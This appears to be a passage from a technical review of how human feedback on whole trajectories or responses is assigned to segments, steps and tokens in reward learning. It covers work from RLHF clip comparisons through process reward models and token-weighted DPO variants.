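Christiano and colleagues trained each simulated robot on about 700 human comparisons of clips and each Atari agent on about 5,500. Each comparison gives at most one bit of information about what people want, so 700 comparisons can give up to 700 bits, while a ranking of twelve games gives less than 29. The clips also came from the agent as it learned, so people could mark down new behaviour that exploited a mistake in the reward model.

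"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" found single frames much less useful than clips. Longer clips taught the reward model more per clip but less per frame. Using clips shorter than one or two seconds saved the contractors hardly any time, because they first had to work out what was going on. Beyond that length, the time per answer grew roughly linearly with clip length, so the paper used clips of one to two seconds. T-REX didn't have this limit on its 50-step segments, because nobody had to watch them.

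### Why yes-or-no answers favour short segments

Du and colleagues worked out how much an agent gains from more frequent feedback. They cut each episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments, with a reward between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$ at each step. After a segment with return $R$, a simulated judge gives a thumbs up with probability

$$\mu(R) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-R}}$$

and otherwise a thumbs down. They measure learning by the total return that the agent loses over $K$ episodes, compared with the best possible agent. Their upper bound on this loss contains the factor

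$$\exp\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

They also prove that no algorithm can avoid it. In some tasks, every algorithm's loss grows at least as fast as almost the same factor multiplied by $\sqrt{mK}$. For $H = 100$ and $r_{\max} = 0.1$, the numbers are:

| Segments per episode, $m$ | Largest possible return of a segment | Exponential factor | Factor times $\sqrt{m}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 148 | 148 |
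| 2 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 10.5 |

The exponential comes from $\mu$, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. A full run with a return of 10 gets a thumbs up 99.995% of the time, and a run with a return of 9 gets one 99.988% of the time. Telling these two kinds of run apart at two standard errors takes about 110,000 answers for each kind. If the judge instead rates ten equal segments of each run, the segments have returns of 1 and 0.9 and get a thumbs up 73.1% and 71.1% of the time. About 4,000 answers for each kind, from 400 runs, are then enough.

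The $\sqrt{m}$ in the last column appears because each answer adds its own randomness. In this example, going from 10 segments to 100 makes the product worse. In the paper's simulations, which used larger rewards, the agent's losses fell rapidly as $m$ rose, so the exponential factor mattered more.

Copying a trajectory's label to its segments doesn't provide this benefit. A program can turn one thumbs up into ten inherited labels, but that thumbs up came from the flat end of the curve, so the ten labels still contain almost no information about whether the return was 9 or 10.

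Bradley–Terry comparisons follow the same curve, with $R$ as the difference between two returns, so people should compare segments that are close in quality. Copying labels from whole runs works better when the runs are far apart in quality, so a designer who plans to copy labels should collect different recordings from one who plans to ask people about segments.

More segments barely help when the judge reports numbers. Here Du and colleagues add independent noise to each step's reward, and the judge reports the noisy sum for each segment. The lowest achievable loss then grows with $\sqrt{HK}$ and, apart from a logarithmic factor, doesn't depend on $m$. A sum has no flat ends, so 9 and 10 are as easy to tell apart as 0 and 1. Ten noisy segment scores also add up to the same total, with the same noise, as one score for the run, and the agent only needs to estimate totals well. (The paper's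 abstract attributes this result to yes-or-no feedback, apparently because some words have dropped out. The theorems and experiments agree with each other.)

The result for sums assumes that a judge's error grows with the square root of a segment's length. A person scoring a 1,000-step game might make much larger errors than this assumption implies, for example by forgetting the first half. Shorter segments would then help with numerical scores too.

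### Equal segments and natural breaks

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends both results to tasks with too many states to list, where the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. The exponential factor remains for yes-or-no answers, and $m$ still barely matters when the feedback is a sum.

They also let the algorithm choose where to cut each run after seeing it. In their bound for yes-or-no answers, a segment of $\ell$ steps contributes

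$$e^{\ell r_{\max}} + 2 + e^{-\ell r_{\max}}$$

and the bound grows with the square root of the total. One long segment can therefore dominate. With the same values of $H$ and $r_{\max}$ as before, two 50-step segments contribute 301, while segments of 90 and 10 steps contribute about 8,110. That alone makes the bound five times as large.

Equal segments give the best bound for any fixed number of segments, and they did best in simulations with four and six segments per episode. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm or analysis could benefit from unequal segments.

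Unequal segments may still be better for human judges. The theory assumes that a judge is equally reliable wherever a segment starts, but a person probably finds it easier to judge one complete attempt to grasp a cup than a segment that contains the end of one attempt and the start of the next.

### When one label per run is enough

*Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) compared labels on full episodes with labels on single steps. A simulated robot arm had four tasks, including putting an object into a box and stacking a banana, and the reward model worked from camera images. The true reward was 1 when the task was solved and 0 otherwise. An episode ended 20 steps after success or at step 400, so labelling every step of a successful episode "success" would usually mislabel most of those steps.

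Their method for episode labels starts with a rough correction. It labels the steps of a successful episode 0 up to a chosen time $t_0$ and 1 after that, and labels every step of the unlabelled episodes 0. It then splits the recordings in half and trains a model on each half. Each model relabels the half it wasn't trained on, and a new pair of models is trained on those predictions. This keeps a model from merely confirming labels it has memorized.

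With 181 to 371 successful episodes per task, this method was among the best on every task and sometimes scored nearly as well as training on the true reward. Plain imitation of the same episodes reached between one third and two thirds of the true-reward score.

With step labels, 16 to 47 episodes per task were enough to come close to the true reward, but only if the model also learned from the unlabelled episodes, again with every step marked 0. Models trained on the step-labelled episodes alone sometimes did no better than imitation. When the model used both, eight times as many step labels made little difference.

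Konyushkova and colleagues conclude that designers with 200 to 300 successful demonstrations don't need step labels, while those with only 20 to 50 could benefit from them. The first half of that advice is too optimistic, because they used step labels on another 59 to 101 episodes per task to choose $t_0$ and other settings. The method trained without step labels therefore used more of them for tuning than the competing method used for training. Repeated relabelling did make the results less sensitive to these settings, so a designer might need fewer step labels for tuning.

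The labels also came from the simulator, so the experiment doesn't measure how long people would take or how often they would be wrong. The agents learned with an algorithm that stays close to imitation, which may make it less sensitive to bad rewards. When Konyushkova and colleagues tried a different algorithm, D4PG, with a learned reward, it failed on all four tasks, although it scored reasonably well on two of them with the true reward.

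### Marking stages instead of scoring moments

Many robot reward models now predict progress, a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the task is done. The easiest label to produce is a frame's position in the recording, so the middle frame gets 0.5. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this fails when a robot folds T-shirts. Flattening a shirt can take a few motions or many, so a fully flattened shirt can get any label from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the recording. Like a segment with an inherited label, the frame gets a label that depends on the whole recording.

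In SARM, people watch each video and mark where every subtask starts and ends. A program then works out the average share $\bar\alpha_k$ of a recording that subtask $k$ takes up, and gives frame $t$ the label

$$y_t = \sum_{j<k} \bar\alpha_j + \bar\alpha_k\,\frac{t-s_k}{e_k-s_k}$$

where subtask $k$ runs from frame $s_k$ to frame $e_k$. If grabbing the shirt takes 10% of a recording on average and flattening it takes 40%, the frame where flattening ends gets 0.5 in every recording.

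In this method, people mark the boundaries between subtasks, and the program spreads progress evenly between those marks. A few marks per video fix the worst errors, but within a subtask the label still measures elapsed time. Chen and colleagues also discard videos that contain serious mistakes or lack a subtask, so no label reflects progress that the robot lost through such a mistake.

SARM correctly classified the outcomes of 35 out of 36 real robot runs, compared with 27 for ReWiND, which relies on frame positions. SARM also has a separate network for recognizing the current stage, so better labels may explain only part of the gap. Chen and colleagues then used SARM's scores to give more weight to the demonstrations that made progress. With this weighting, the robot folded shirts successfully in 83% of trials that started with a flattened shirt and 67% that started with a crumpled one,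 compared with 8% and 0% for ordinary imitation.

### Do people judge a clip by its reward?

The usual loss for comparing clips assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people also consider where a clip starts and ends.

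Suppose an agent loses a point for every step it takes to reach a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both partial returns are −2, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either clip, but most people would surely prefer the first.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. For tasks without randomness,

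$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

where $R(\sigma)$ is the partial return and $V^*(s)$ is the best return still available from state $s$. If the agent starts five steps from the goal, $V^*(s_{\text{start}}) = -5$. Two steps towards the goal leave it three steps away, for a regret of $-5-(-2-3) = 0$. Two steps in the wrong direction leave it seven steps away, for a regret of $-5-(-2-7) = 4$. Putting the difference in regret into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 98% chance that people prefer the first clip.

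To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught online workers to control a delivery van on a grid. Roads cost money, the destination paid $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. The workers then compared clips of three moves each. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

| Model of the answers | Average loss on held-out answers |
|---|---|
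| Coin toss | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Free weights on start value, partial return and end value | 0.548 |

Regret predicted the answers better than partial return did, but neither predicted them very well. A loss of 0.573 means the model typically gave the recorded answer a probability of about 56%. Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from pairs that people called equal.

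In the last row, the fitted weights are 0.94 for the value of the end state and −0.53 for the value of the start state, relative to a weight of 1 for partial return. Under regret, they would be 1 and −1. So people counted the situation at the end of a clip almost as much as the money earned during it, but corrected only about half as much as they should have under regret for how good the situation had been at the start.

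An honest answer about a clip can contradict the order of the two returns, as an inherited label can, but the answer is at least based on what happened in the clip.

### What the mismatch does to the learned reward

The partial-return model, which fits summed rewards to the workers' answers, sometimes failed badly. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best behaviour scores 1, it scored −12.7 on the first batch of answers, while the regret model scored 0.999. Most of this gap arises because comparisons of equal-length clips can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward, and has little to do with how people judge clips. Runs in this task can end early, so that constant can decide whether the agent finishes or stalls. Once Knox and colleagues added clips in which the run ended before the last step, both models learned near-optimal behaviour from the full dataset. With fewer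 answers, the regret model succeeded more often.

They also varied the length of the clips from 1 to 20 steps in 30 random grid worlds. Each model learned from simulated answers that followed its own assumptions. With error-free answers, the partial-return model improved a lot as clips got longer (an average rank correlation of 0.80 between length and success), while the regret model showed no significant trend. The regret model did better on clips of up to six steps, and the two were about equal at 20. The choice between the models therefore seems to matter most for short clips, which are the easiest to label.

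A segment's regret is the sum of how far each action falls short of the best one. If people do answer by regret, an ordinary reward model, which adds up step scores, should therefore learn to penalize each action by its shortfall instead of learning the reward. An agent that maximizes these scores can still behave well, for the same reason that Jia and colleagues could safely use advantages as rewards. But the unsettled constant remains a problem, and in Knox and colleagues' simulations the partial-return model did worse on answers based on regret than on answers based on partial return.

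### Whole runs or a guess about the future

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses these findings as a reason to compare full trajectories. Its experiments simulate people's answers, and simulating realistic answers about short segments would require computing regret, which takes a great deal of computation in tasks with continuous states and actions. If two full trajectories share the same start and end states, the values of those states cancel, and the trajectory with the higher return also has the lower regret. The simulated answers can then follow total reward without contradicting the evidence from people.

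The paper acknowledges that this makes credit assignment harder and suggests that the difficulty explains some of the noise in its results. One of its tasks, controlling a patient's insulin, lasts 5,760 steps, and a single answer has to cover all of them. The method handles this partly by starting from a human-written reward function and learning only a correction to it.

This is a good reason to simulate answers about full trajectories, but not to expect real people to answer such questions well, since nobody in these experiments had to watch 5,760 steps.

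Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, keep the segments and change the model of the judge. They object that regret requires people to know the best possible behaviour, which they often don't. Their judge instead adds up the reward in the segment and guesses how well the agent they are watching will do afterwards. For a segment of $L$ steps, the judge's score is

$$R(\sigma) + \gamma^{L-1}\big(Q(s_L,a_L) + \xi\big)$$

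where $R(\sigma)$ covers the steps before the last one, $Q(s_L,a_L)$ is the return the agent can expect from the last step onwards, $\xi$ is the error in the judge's guess, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. The probability of preferring one segment again follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

SP3O doesn't subtract the value of the starting state, so a judge who followed it would tend to prefer a badly played segment from a strong position to a well-played one from a weak position. The weight on the start value for Knox and colleagues' subjects was −0.53, about halfway between 0 in SP3O and −1 in the regret model.

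Assmus and colleagues derive a trade-off in segment length, and in a small experiment both very short and very long segments did worse. Very short segments do worse partly because they depend heavily on the judge's forecast of the future. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error in that forecast keeps 91% of its weight in a 10-step segment but only 37% in a 100-step one. Long segments have other problems, including the flat ends of the curve.

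### Peaks and endings

Judgments of whole runs can also depend on the order of events. Psychologists have found that people often remember an experience by its most intense moment and its end, a pattern called the *peak-end rule*. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this and then spent 30 more seconds in slightly warmer water. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

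Suppose a person rates a game by averaging the values of its best moment and its last one. A steady game with moments worth 5, 5, 5 and 5 has a total of 20 and a rating of 5. A game with moments worth 1, 1, 9 and 7 has a lower total, 18, but a rating of 8, so the person ranks it higher. Copying that ranking to the segments then labels the second game's two opening moments, each worth 1, as better than any moment in the steady game.

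Dividing the label doesn't solve this. If the second game's moments came in the order 7, 9, 1, 1, the person would give it a 5 instead of an 8. No fixed scores for the four moments can explain both judgments, because their sum is the same in any order. A reward model with memory, like the ones Early and colleagues tested, could fit such judgments, but an agent trained on it would learn to save its best play for the end.

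Short clips should reduce the problem because a person has less time to forget the beginning, but the end of a clip could still have too much influence. B-Pref's myopic teacher roughly imitates this bias by giving the last steps of a segment most of the weight. How strongly the peak-end rule affects reward learning is unknown. The cold-water experiment measured people's memories of their own pain, and someone comparing two recordings of a robot may weigh the beginning and end more evenly.

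## How are judgments of whole responses passed to steps and tokens in language models?

A language model writes one token at a time, but people usually compare finished responses. A response can contain hundreds of tokens, so training has to turn one judgment into a small adjustment for each token.

Copying a whole response's label to its parts is easier to justify in language models than in games, provided that each label goes to a *prefix* (the prompt plus everything written so far), not a passage from the middle. These labels estimate the chance of success from the end of the prefix. Methods that weight tokens unequally have beaten uniform methods on most tests, although AI models labelled the preferences in much of that work.

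### From one judgment to many tokens

The simplest method is to give every token the label of the whole response. In reinforcement learning, that label is often an advantage. In a common version, a program scores several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. If an answer scores 1 and the average is 0.4, all its tokens get 0.6, including those in a sentence that was wrong.

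Direct preference optimisation (DPO) divides the judgment of a whole response among its tokens by fitting a sum of terms, one per token, to people's preferences. It calculates these terms from the language model's own probabilities, so it needs no separate reward model.

Researchers can also estimate a step's value by sampling continuations. They stop a response after the step, have the model finish it many times, and count how many of the completions succeed. This takes computing time instead of human time, but it requires an automatic way to check the results, such as comparing them with the known answer to a maths problem.

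### Why a prefix can inherit a label

Let $z$ be 1 if a response turns out to be correct and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h_t$ be the prefix after step $t$. Copying $z$ to every prefix and averaging over many responses gives

$$V(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[z \mid h_t]$$

which is the chance that the model succeeds if it carries on from $h_t$. Each response that passes through $h_t$ is one fair trial of what happens next. A passage from the middle has no such meaning, because its average also depends on whatever usually comes before it.

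Suppose a model solves a problem in two steps. It first chooses a good or a bad setup, equally often. It then writes either a line of checking or a plain line, neither of which affects the answer. Good setups lead to a correct answer 80% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time. The model writes the checking line after 80% of good setups but only 20% of bad ones. In 100 responses, this gives:

| First step | Second step | Responses | Correct |
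|---|---|---|---|
| Good setup | Checking line | 40 | 32 |
| Good setup | Plain line | 10 | 8 |
| Bad setup | Checking line | 10 | 2 |
| Bad setup | Plain line | 40 | 8 |

If the second line inherits labels without the setup before it, the checking line averages 34/50 = 0.68 and the plain line 16/50 = 0.32. The checking line averages higher only because it tends to follow a good setup. Copying the labels to prefixes removes this error. The good setup averages 40/50 = 0.8, and the good setup with a checking line averages 32/40 = 0.8, so adding the line does not change the average.

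The 0.8 is a value and not a reward. If training paid 0.8 for each prefix, the model could collect it again by adding another checking line. What a step contributes is the change in value:

$$A_t = V(h_t) - V(h_{t-1})$$

The good setup raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, so it gets a credit of 0.3. The checking line doesn't change the chance, so it gets 0, and reaching the correct answer gets 0.2. These credits add up to 0.5, which is the outcome (1) minus the starting chance of success (0.5). *Knowing When to Ask* credits segments of tool-using agents' trajectories in a similar way.

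A prefix's value also depends on which model finishes the response. A stronger model might recover from a bad setup 60% of the time, which would triple the prefix's value even though the setup is no better.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sampled 100 solutions to each grade-school maths problem in their training set. They labelled each solution by automatically checking its answer, without using human preferences. They then trained a *verifier* to predict that label after every token, so each prefix was given the same label as the whole solution. At test time, they kept the solution the verifier scored highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

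The verifier trained to make a prediction at every prefix learned more slowly than one that made a single prediction at the end, but it eventually performed better and overfitted less. With dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, the single-prediction verifier performed about as well, so part of the benefit of labelling every prefix is probably regularization.

The averages have a clear meaning only with enough data, and a long prefix rarely occurs twice. A verifier has to generalize from similar prefixes, so it could still learn to give high scores to lines that check the work when it can't distinguish a good setup from a bad one. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their verifiers often relied on coarse heuristics, because even small verifiers worked well. Results got worse when the verifier chose among more than 400 solutions, which they attributed to wrong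 solutions that it scored highly.

### Human labels for reasoning steps

A mathematical solution is unsound if any step contains a mistake, just as a keychain in multiple-instance learning opens the door if any key works. If a solution reaches the right final answer, all its steps can safely be labelled "correct" unless flawed reasoning happened to produce that answer. Labelling every step of a failed solution "incorrect" mislabels all the steps before the first mistake.

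In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to find the first mistake in each solution. Their training set has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. In the data they collected, 73% of the labelled steps were correct, but only 14% of the solutions reached the right answer. Copying each solution's outcome to all its steps would therefore have mislabelled a large share of the steps.

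They trained a process-supervised reward model on these labels and scored each solution by multiplying its steps' probabilities of being correct, so ten steps at 95% each give a score of about 60%. For comparison, they also trained an outcome-supervised model. They checked each solution's answer automatically and gave every token in the solution the resulting label, as in the earlier verifiers. At test time they used only this model's prediction at the last token, so the experiment doesn't show how well its earlier predictions located mistakes.

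Each reward model then picked the best of many solutions to each problem. With the process-supervised model, the system solved 78.2% of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. On 234 newer exam questions, it solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% with the outcome-supervised model and 61.3% with a majority vote among the solutions.

The outcome-supervised reward model learned from about ten times as many solutions as the process-supervised one, whose human labels were mostly for wrong solutions that had fooled an earlier reward model. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller models on identical solutions, with their large process-supervised model replacing the human labellers. Step labels beat outcome labels at every dataset size. Outcome labels from the large model also beat automatic answer checking, because the large model could reject a right answer that came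 from bad reasoning.

Labelling convincing wrong solutions made the step labels about 2.6 times as data-efficient. Jia and colleagues' theorem allows gaps that grow with length, so it is compatible with the advantage of step labels. Lightman and colleagues tested only how well reward models choose among finished solutions, and didn't use the step scores to train the model that writes the solutions.

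### Sampled labels and their errors

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labellers with sampled continuations. In one version, a step counts as good if at least one continuation reaches the known answer. This is a generous test. With eight continuations, the bad setup from the example would pass

$$1 - 0.8^8 = 83\%$$

of the time. On a very hard problem, the same rule can be too strict. If a correct step leads to the right answer only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail 66% of the time, and the step gets a bad label.

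Using the share of continuations that succeed avoids the all-or-nothing rule, but eight samples give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of 0.18 when the true chance of success is one half. Even an exact value wouldn't show whether a step is valid, because a model can recover from a mistake or fail after a sound step.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that step labels estimated from sampled completions generally produced worse reward models than labels from people or from a language model that judged each step.

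*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) compares step and outcome labels on tasks that require several tools. Reward models trained on step labels were better at picking a correct trajectory than those trained on outcome labels, by 19% for trajectories from a base model and 11% for trajectories from a fine-tuned one. People checked the benchmark's answers and step labels, but the reward models were trained on synthetic data, so the result supports step labels for tool use but doesn't show how well human labels would work in training.

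### How DPO divides a preference

DPO starts with a *reference model*, usually the language model before preference training. It gives each token an implicit reward, which depends on how much more likely the token has become:

$$\hat r_t = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_{t-1})}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training discourages changes from the reference. For a preferred response $y^w$ and a rejected one $y^l$, the loss is

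$$-\log \sigma\Big(\sum_t \hat r_t^{\,w} - \sum_t \hat r_t^{\,l}\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry loss on full responses, with $\hat r_t$ as the token scores.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) divides a preference label among tokens, because the preference constrains only the sum of the token scores in each response. But each update raises the log-probability of every token in the preferred response and lowers that of every token in the rejected one, all with equal weight. This is why later papers describe DPO as treating all tokens alike. If both responses open with the same words, the changes to those words cancel, so the preference has an effect only from the first difference onward.

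DPO's token terms also have a prefix-value interpretation. Let $R(y)$ be the sum of a response's token terms. Because the model's probabilities for all possible continuations add up to 1,

$$\sum_{i\le t}\hat r_i = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{R(y)/\beta} \mid h_t\big]$$

where the average covers the ways in which the reference model might finish the response. The right side is a kind of prefix value that gives extra weight to high-scoring continuations, and each token's term is the change in it. In the two-step example, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and $\beta = 1$, a perfectly trained model would credit the good setup with 0.24, the bad setup with −0.32 and the checking line with 0.

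Unlike an ordinary reward model, DPO can't freely move credit between steps, because the token probabilities at each step have to add up to 1. If it learned the right total for every possible response, it could divide those totals among the steps in only one way. Real training uses a few responses per prompt, so the result can be far from this ideal.

The same idea turns automatic answer checks into step scores. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) fits a sum of such token terms to whether each answer is correct, then uses the individual terms as rewards. Nobody has to label the steps or sample extra continuations from them.

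### TokenRatio lifts the preference to every step

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, compare the two responses token by token. Their method pairs the first token of the preferred response with the first token of the rejected one, then the second with the second, and so on. At step $t$, it models the chance that the preferred response's token is better as

$$p_t = \sigma\big(S(h_{t-1}^w, y_t^w) - S(h_{t-1}^l, y_t^l)\big)$$

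In one version, the score $S$ is the expected return if the reference model finishes the response after that token. Each comparison is then between two prefixes, so the method resembles T-REX with prefixes in place of segments. In the other version, $S$ is the token's advantage.

The tokens in a pair follow different prefixes, so the method must also correct for how good each prefix already was. Otherwise a token could get credit for the text before it. The first version trains a small extra network to estimate the correction, and the second calculates it from the two models' probabilities.

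Nguyen and colleagues argue that this does more than copy the response's label to each token, because every comparison takes the prefixes into account. That is a real difference, but one preference between finished responses still determines the direction of each comparison. If the preferred response opens with a false claim and corrects it later, the comparisons of the openings will probably be wrong.

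Their theory multiplies the step probabilities to get the probability that one full response beats the other, which implies that a response wins only by winning every step. If a response has a 0.8 probability of winning each of two steps, it wins overall with probability 0.64 and the other response wins with probability 0.04. In the remaining 32% of cases, each response wins one step and the formula gives no winner, although a person would still pick one. Judging from the formula, the proof that the method finds the best policy therefore doesn't seem to cover ordinary preferences.

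The loss also stops at the end of the shorter response. If the decisive mistake in the longer response comes after that point, no comparison includes it.

The table shows average scores on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Programs can check the answers to these tests, but AI models labelled the training preferences. TDPO is an earlier token-level version of DPO.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
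|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 63.8 | 55.6 |
| DPO | 66.2 | 59.3 |
| TDPO | 67.9 | 58.4 |
| TokenRatio, expected return | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| TokenRatio, advantage | 70.5 | 60.7 |
| TokenRatio without the prefix correction | 68.4 | not given |
| TokenRatio, expected return, 10% of preferences reversed | 67.5 | not given |

On Llama, the prefix correction accounts for about half of the gain over DPO. Reversing 10% of the preferences removes about 70% of that gain. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the method is not brittle, but they compare it with DPO and TDPO trained on unreversed preferences, so the test doesn't show which method handles errors best. TokenRatio took 1.4 to 1.5 times as long to train as DPO.

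### Giving important tokens more weight

A few words can decide whether an answer to a dangerous question is acceptable. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, try to find those words and multiply their terms in DPO's sum by larger weights. In their best version, they train one extra model with DPO on the preferences as given ($\pi^+$) and another on the same preferences reversed ($\pi^-$). A token in a preferred response then gets the weight

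$$w_t = \exp\left(\log\frac{\pi^+(y_t \mid h_{t-1})}{\pi^-(y_t \mid h_{t-1})}\right)$$

with the logarithm limited to between −0.5 and 1.5. The weights therefore range from 0.61 to 4.48. In rejected responses, the sign of the logarithm is reversed, so tokens that the reversed model favours count more.

On Anthropic's human preference dataset about helpful and harmless answers, the share of safe responses from a Llama 2 model rose from 56.7% with DPO to 92.6% with TIS-DPO. On a second safety dataset, it rose from 74.4% to 96.7%, while weighting all tokens equally gave 74.9%. An automatic classifier judged each response's safety.

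Random weights did far worse, at 21%, but they are a poor control. Liu and colleagues drew them from between −0.5 and 1.5, so if the draws were uniform, about a quarter of the tokens had negative weights and training pushed those tokens in the wrong direction.

When AI models had labelled the preferences, TIS-DPO improved general ability much less than it had improved safety, beating DPO by only 0.4 and 0.6 points on the six-test average in the TokenRatio experiments. Weighting tokens may help most when a few words determine the judgment, although the safety and general tests also differ in other ways. The weights come from the same preferences as the rest of the training, so a confounded feature could get a high weight.

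### A bound on wrong preferences

Liu and colleagues motivate the weights with a bound on how often a preferred response has a lower average token reward than the rejected one. Nguyen, Phi and colleagues (2026), in *CTPD*, extend the bound from tokens to short spans of text. Let $\Delta$ be the expected difference between the two averages. If the responses have $n_w$ and $n_l$ spans, whose rewards vary over ranges of width $c_w$ and $c_l$, then

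$$P(\text{preferred} \le \text{rejected}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{2\Delta^2}{c_w^2/n_w + c_l^2/n_l}\right)$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\Delta = 0.1$, the bound is 37% for two responses of 100 spans and 0.7% for two of 500 spans. A larger difference in average reward also makes the bound smaller. *TIS-DPO* states this relationship backwards in the sentence after its theorem.

CTPD's version assumes the span rewards are independent. This is unrealistic for text, because a wrong first step usually spoils the steps after it. If rewards were identical within blocks of 20 spans, 500 spans would amount to only 25 independent values, and the bound would rise from 0.7% to 78%.

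Also, the bound applies to errors in comparing whole responses, not to errors in labels copied to tokens. For a single pair of spans with the same numbers, the bound is 99%, which rules out almost nothing. Like the flip rate for segments, it is low only when the pieces are long.

CTPD uses the weights to train a small model with help from a larger teacher model. The two models split text into tokens differently, so CTPD matches spans that cover exactly the same characters. The teacher supplies the span weights and replaces the usual reference model.

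Nguyen and colleagues trained models on AI-labelled preferences and evaluated them on the same six tests as in *TokenRatio*. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 65.6 with DPO, 66.2 with TIS-DPO and 67.4 with CTPD. A 1-billion-parameter model averaged 41.7, 42.6 and 43.3, respectively.

Better token weights explain only part of CTPD's gain. When the small 8-billion-parameter model served as its own reference, its average fell to 65.3, slightly below DPO's. When the teacher remained the reference but small models estimated the weights, the average was 65.9. CTPD clearly beat TIS-DPO only when the teacher both estimated the weights and served as the reference.

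### What kind of noise do the weights correct?

Two other methods also weight tokens but assume different sources of error. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, assume that the preferences are correct but the model's estimate of each token's reward is noisy. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, assume that some preferences favour the worse response, which reverses the training signal for every token in the pair.

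In Se-DPO, the ideal weight for a token is proportional to

$$\frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

where $r_t^*$ is its true reward and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the error in the estimate. A token with twice the reward and half the variance of another should get four times the weight. Training can't observe either quantity, so a small network sets the weight from the size of DPO's current token term and the reference model's uncertainty at that point. The weights average 1 within each response.

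PORT ranks the probabilities of all the tokens in a training batch. If $F_{w,t}$ and $F_{l,t}$ are the ranks, from 0 to 1, of the $t$-th tokens in the preferred and rejected responses, their shared weight is

$$w_t = 1.5\,\exp\big(-0.3\,(F_{l,t} - F_{w,t})\big)$$

A pair of tokens gets less weight when the model gives the rejected token an unexpectedly high probability, which may mean the preference is reversed.

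The table compares both methods with uniform DPO. The Se-DPO rows are for Llama 3 8B. AI models judged the responses in every row.

| Method | Training preferences | Measure | Uniform DPO | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Se-DPO | Labelled by a reward model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 40.8% | 50.6% |
| Se-DPO | Labelled by a reward model | Arena-Hard win rate | 36.2% | 43.3% |
| Se-DPO | Labelled by a reward model | MT-Bench score | 8.2 | 6.9 |
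| PORT | Human, 20% reversed at random | Share of safe responses | 45% | 56% |
| PORT | Human, 40% reversed at random | Share of safe responses | 38% | 53% |
| PORT | Human, close pairs reversed more often | Share of safe responses | 38% | 49% |

Se-DPO made large gains on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard but scored well below DPO on MT-Bench, a trade-off that Zhao and colleagues do not explain. Se-DPO's responses were also longer, though it kept a large lead on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for length.

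Most of the gain over DPO came from updating the token weights during training. When Zhao and colleagues fixed the weights early in training, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 41.2%, barely above DPO's. Only 56% of the tokens with the largest implicit rewards early in training were still among the largest at the end. This change is a problem for any method that calculates weights once, but it doesn't show that the final weights identify the words people cared about.

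PORT addresses errors closer to those in copied labels, since one wrong preference affects many tokens. On the AlpacaFarm benchmark with 30% of preferences reversed, it raised Llama 2's win rate from 56.8% to 67.6%. For a newer model, Qwen3 4B, it raised the rate from 46.3% to 53.6%, but a method that selects whole training examples reached 53.8%.

PORT's weights follow its theory only loosely. In the theory, the weight should be reduced where a wrong preference is likely and the token would cause a large update. Zhu and colleagues use the difference in ranks as a substitute and report that it has a correlation of 0.45 with a measure of update size, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in that measure. When errors are uniformly random, their guarantee of improvement also fails at the start of training, because the model can't yet distinguish correct preferences from reversed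 ones.

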